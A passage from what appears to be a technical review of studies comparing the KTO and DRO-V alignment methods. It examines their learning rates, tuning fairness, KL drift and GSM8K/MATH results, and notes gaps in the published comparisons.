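| Mistral-7B | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.319 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.862 | 0.867 | 0.311 | 0.320 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.315 | 0.323 |

An excellent answer will score badly if it shares few words with the chosen reference. The differences on the three newer models are also tiny, at 0.005 for BERTScore and under 0.01 for ROUGE-L, with no error bars. The only large gap is on Flan-T5 XL, where the KTO model fell well below the supervised baseline's 0.851, so that run probably went wrong. DRO's responses were longer than KTO's with all six models, so the lack of a length correction in the original experiment seems more important.

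### Settings that suited T5

The revision fixed the regularization strength at 1.0 for every method to make the comparison fair, but using the same value in two different losses doesn't make it fair. In the original sweep, 1.0 was the best of three values for DRO-V and the worst for KTO, and it is ten times KTO's default.

Every run used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 1 × 10^−4. That is 20 times the rate recommended for KTO on models of about 8 billion parameters, and the two rates can be compared because the recommendation is also for AdamW.

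The rate was probably bad for DRO too. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* tracks each policy's KL divergence during training. All the methods stayed close to the starting model on Flan-T5 XL, but DRO kept drifting further on the decoder-only models, especially Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, while KTO's divergence sometimes oscillated. This is the most direct published sign that DRO can be unstable on modern models. With normalized rewards and tau at 1, the target log-ratios in DRO's loss are small, so steadily growing divergence means that training was missing those targets.

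A value estimate that is too high could cause this by pushing probability toward responses outside the dataset. A learning rate that is too high could also cause it, even if the value network works correctly. Ji and colleagues trained DRO's policy on models of similar size at rates 200 to 1,000 times lower. RPO stayed stable at the high rate, which is evidence against the rate being the only cause, but nobody seems to have rerun DRO on these models at a lower rate.

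### Right and wrong answers in mathematics

Ji and colleagues ran the fairest test in terms of data. They used KTO and DRO as baselines for DQO, their token-level version of DRO. Each starting model wrote 20 answers to every training problem, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. KTO and DRO then trained on the same marked answers, about 150,000 answers for each dataset with Gemma and Qwen2 and 178,000 with Qwen2.5.

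The Gemma and Qwen2 models were ordinary instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 model, also with 7 billion parameters, was a math model that Ji and colleagues had finetuned on 4,096 long worked solutions and then trained on Olympiad-level problems. The scores below are the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over five rounds of sampled answers. MATH contains competition problems and is harder than GSM8K.

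| Model and test | Correct answers in the training data | Before training | KTO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 31% | 37.9 | 49.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemma, MATH | 19% | 16.1 | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 25% | 69.3 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH | 25% | 48.8 | 49.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2, GSM8K | 63% | 60.8 | 83.5 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2, MATH | 63% | 50.3 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

DRO beat KTO by a wide margin with Gemma and by three to six points with Qwen2.5, but KTO was ahead by about a point with Qwen2. When the models always output their most probable next token instead of sampling, DRO still led with Gemma and Qwen2.5, and the two methods were within half a point with Qwen2. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition, DRO led with Qwen2.5 (17.0 against 15.6) and KTO led with Qwen2 (9.2 against 8.4).

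KTO lost where correct answers were scarce but was competitive where they were a modest majority (second column). This may be because KTO was run without class weights, since Ji and colleagues mention none. On Gemma's MATH answers, KTO's weighting rule would have made each correct answer count 4.3 to 6.5 times as much as each incorrect one. On Qwen2's answers, equal weights were already close to the recommended range. DRO needs no such adjustment because its learned value settles near the average reward.

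If that explanation is right, much of DRO's lead came from a baseline at the right average level, which a single constant or a pair of class weights could also provide. The pattern comes from only three models, which differ in many other ways. Math problems also vary widely in difficulty, and 20 answers to each make a prompt's value easy to learn, so the prompt-dependent part of V may have helped too. A KTO run with balanced weights would show how much that part helped.

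### Who got the tuning

The tuning favored DRO. Ji and colleagues tuned DRO over five values of beta, three learning rates for the policy and two for the value network. For KTO, they reused the settings that had worked best for DPO, citing advice from the KTO paper. The published version of that paper warns against assuming that DPO's best settings carry over to KTO.

KTO's learning rate was 5 × 10^−8 for Gemma and 1 × 10^−7 for the Qwen models, 50 to 100 times below the recommended starting point. DPO at the same settings raised Gemma's GSM8K score to 62.8, compared with 49.3 for KTO, which is consistent with KTO being undertrained.

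However, DRO's learning rates were also low, at 1 × 10^−7 for Gemma and 5 × 10^−7 for the Qwen models, and its batches were four times as large as KTO's. KTO therefore made about four times as many updates in one pass over the data. The learning rate times the number of updates is a crude measure of how far training can move the weights. By that measure, KTO could move them about twice as far as DRO with Gemma and slightly less far than DRO with the Qwen models, so a low learning rate alone doesn't easily explain a 14-point gap on GSM8K.

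Both methods may have needed more training. For the Qwen models, DRO's best learning rate was the highest one tried. With Qwen2.5, a much simpler method beat both. Finetuning on only the correct answers, without a baseline, scored 66.1 on MATH and 23.1 on the AIME, compared with 55.4 and 17.0 for DRO. It ran for three passes at a learning rate of 2 × 10^−5, 40 times DRO's. With Gemma, however, DRO beat this method by ten points on GSM8K.

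DRO also took longer to train than KTO. On eight A100 GPUs, a run with Gemma or Qwen2 took about six hours for DRO and four for KTO, while a run with Qwen2.5 took ten hours for DRO and eight for KTO.

Even with matched tuning, this experiment would only partly answer the question for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Users sometimes click the wrong button, and their standards differ, but labels from a program that checks answers have neither problem. KTO's protection against wrong labels therefore helps little here, and DRO's squared loss carries little risk. Training on users' ratings would test both that protection and that risk.

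### Newer studies leave out one method or both

Most recent work on unpaired feedback includes KTO but not DRO-V. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) compares KTO and BCO with its own method, DDRO, on Pythia and Llama models. With the smallest Pythia model, KTO had the best score on AlpacaEval, 73.6% against 58.4% for DDRO and 42.8% for BCO, but the worst score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The ranking of methods for unpaired data can therefore depend on the benchmark, and both papers that compare DRO with KTO on chat rely on judges' preferences.

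*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) again tests KTO and DDRO without DRO-V, this time on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. It trains KTO with TRL, a widely used Hugging Face library, at the learning rate of 5 × 10^−7 given in the library's documentation. That is a tenth of the rate KTO's developers recommend, so KTO may be undertrained in other papers that follow the same documentation. TRL's ready-made implementation is probably also one reason researchers choose KTO as a baseline so often.

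Matrenok and colleagues left out both methods and compared QRPO only with methods that train on pairs.

No published study appears to report a direct win rate between DRO-V and KTO on a decoder-only chat model, or to compare the two on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from real users. The largest model with reported results for both methods has 8 billion parameters.
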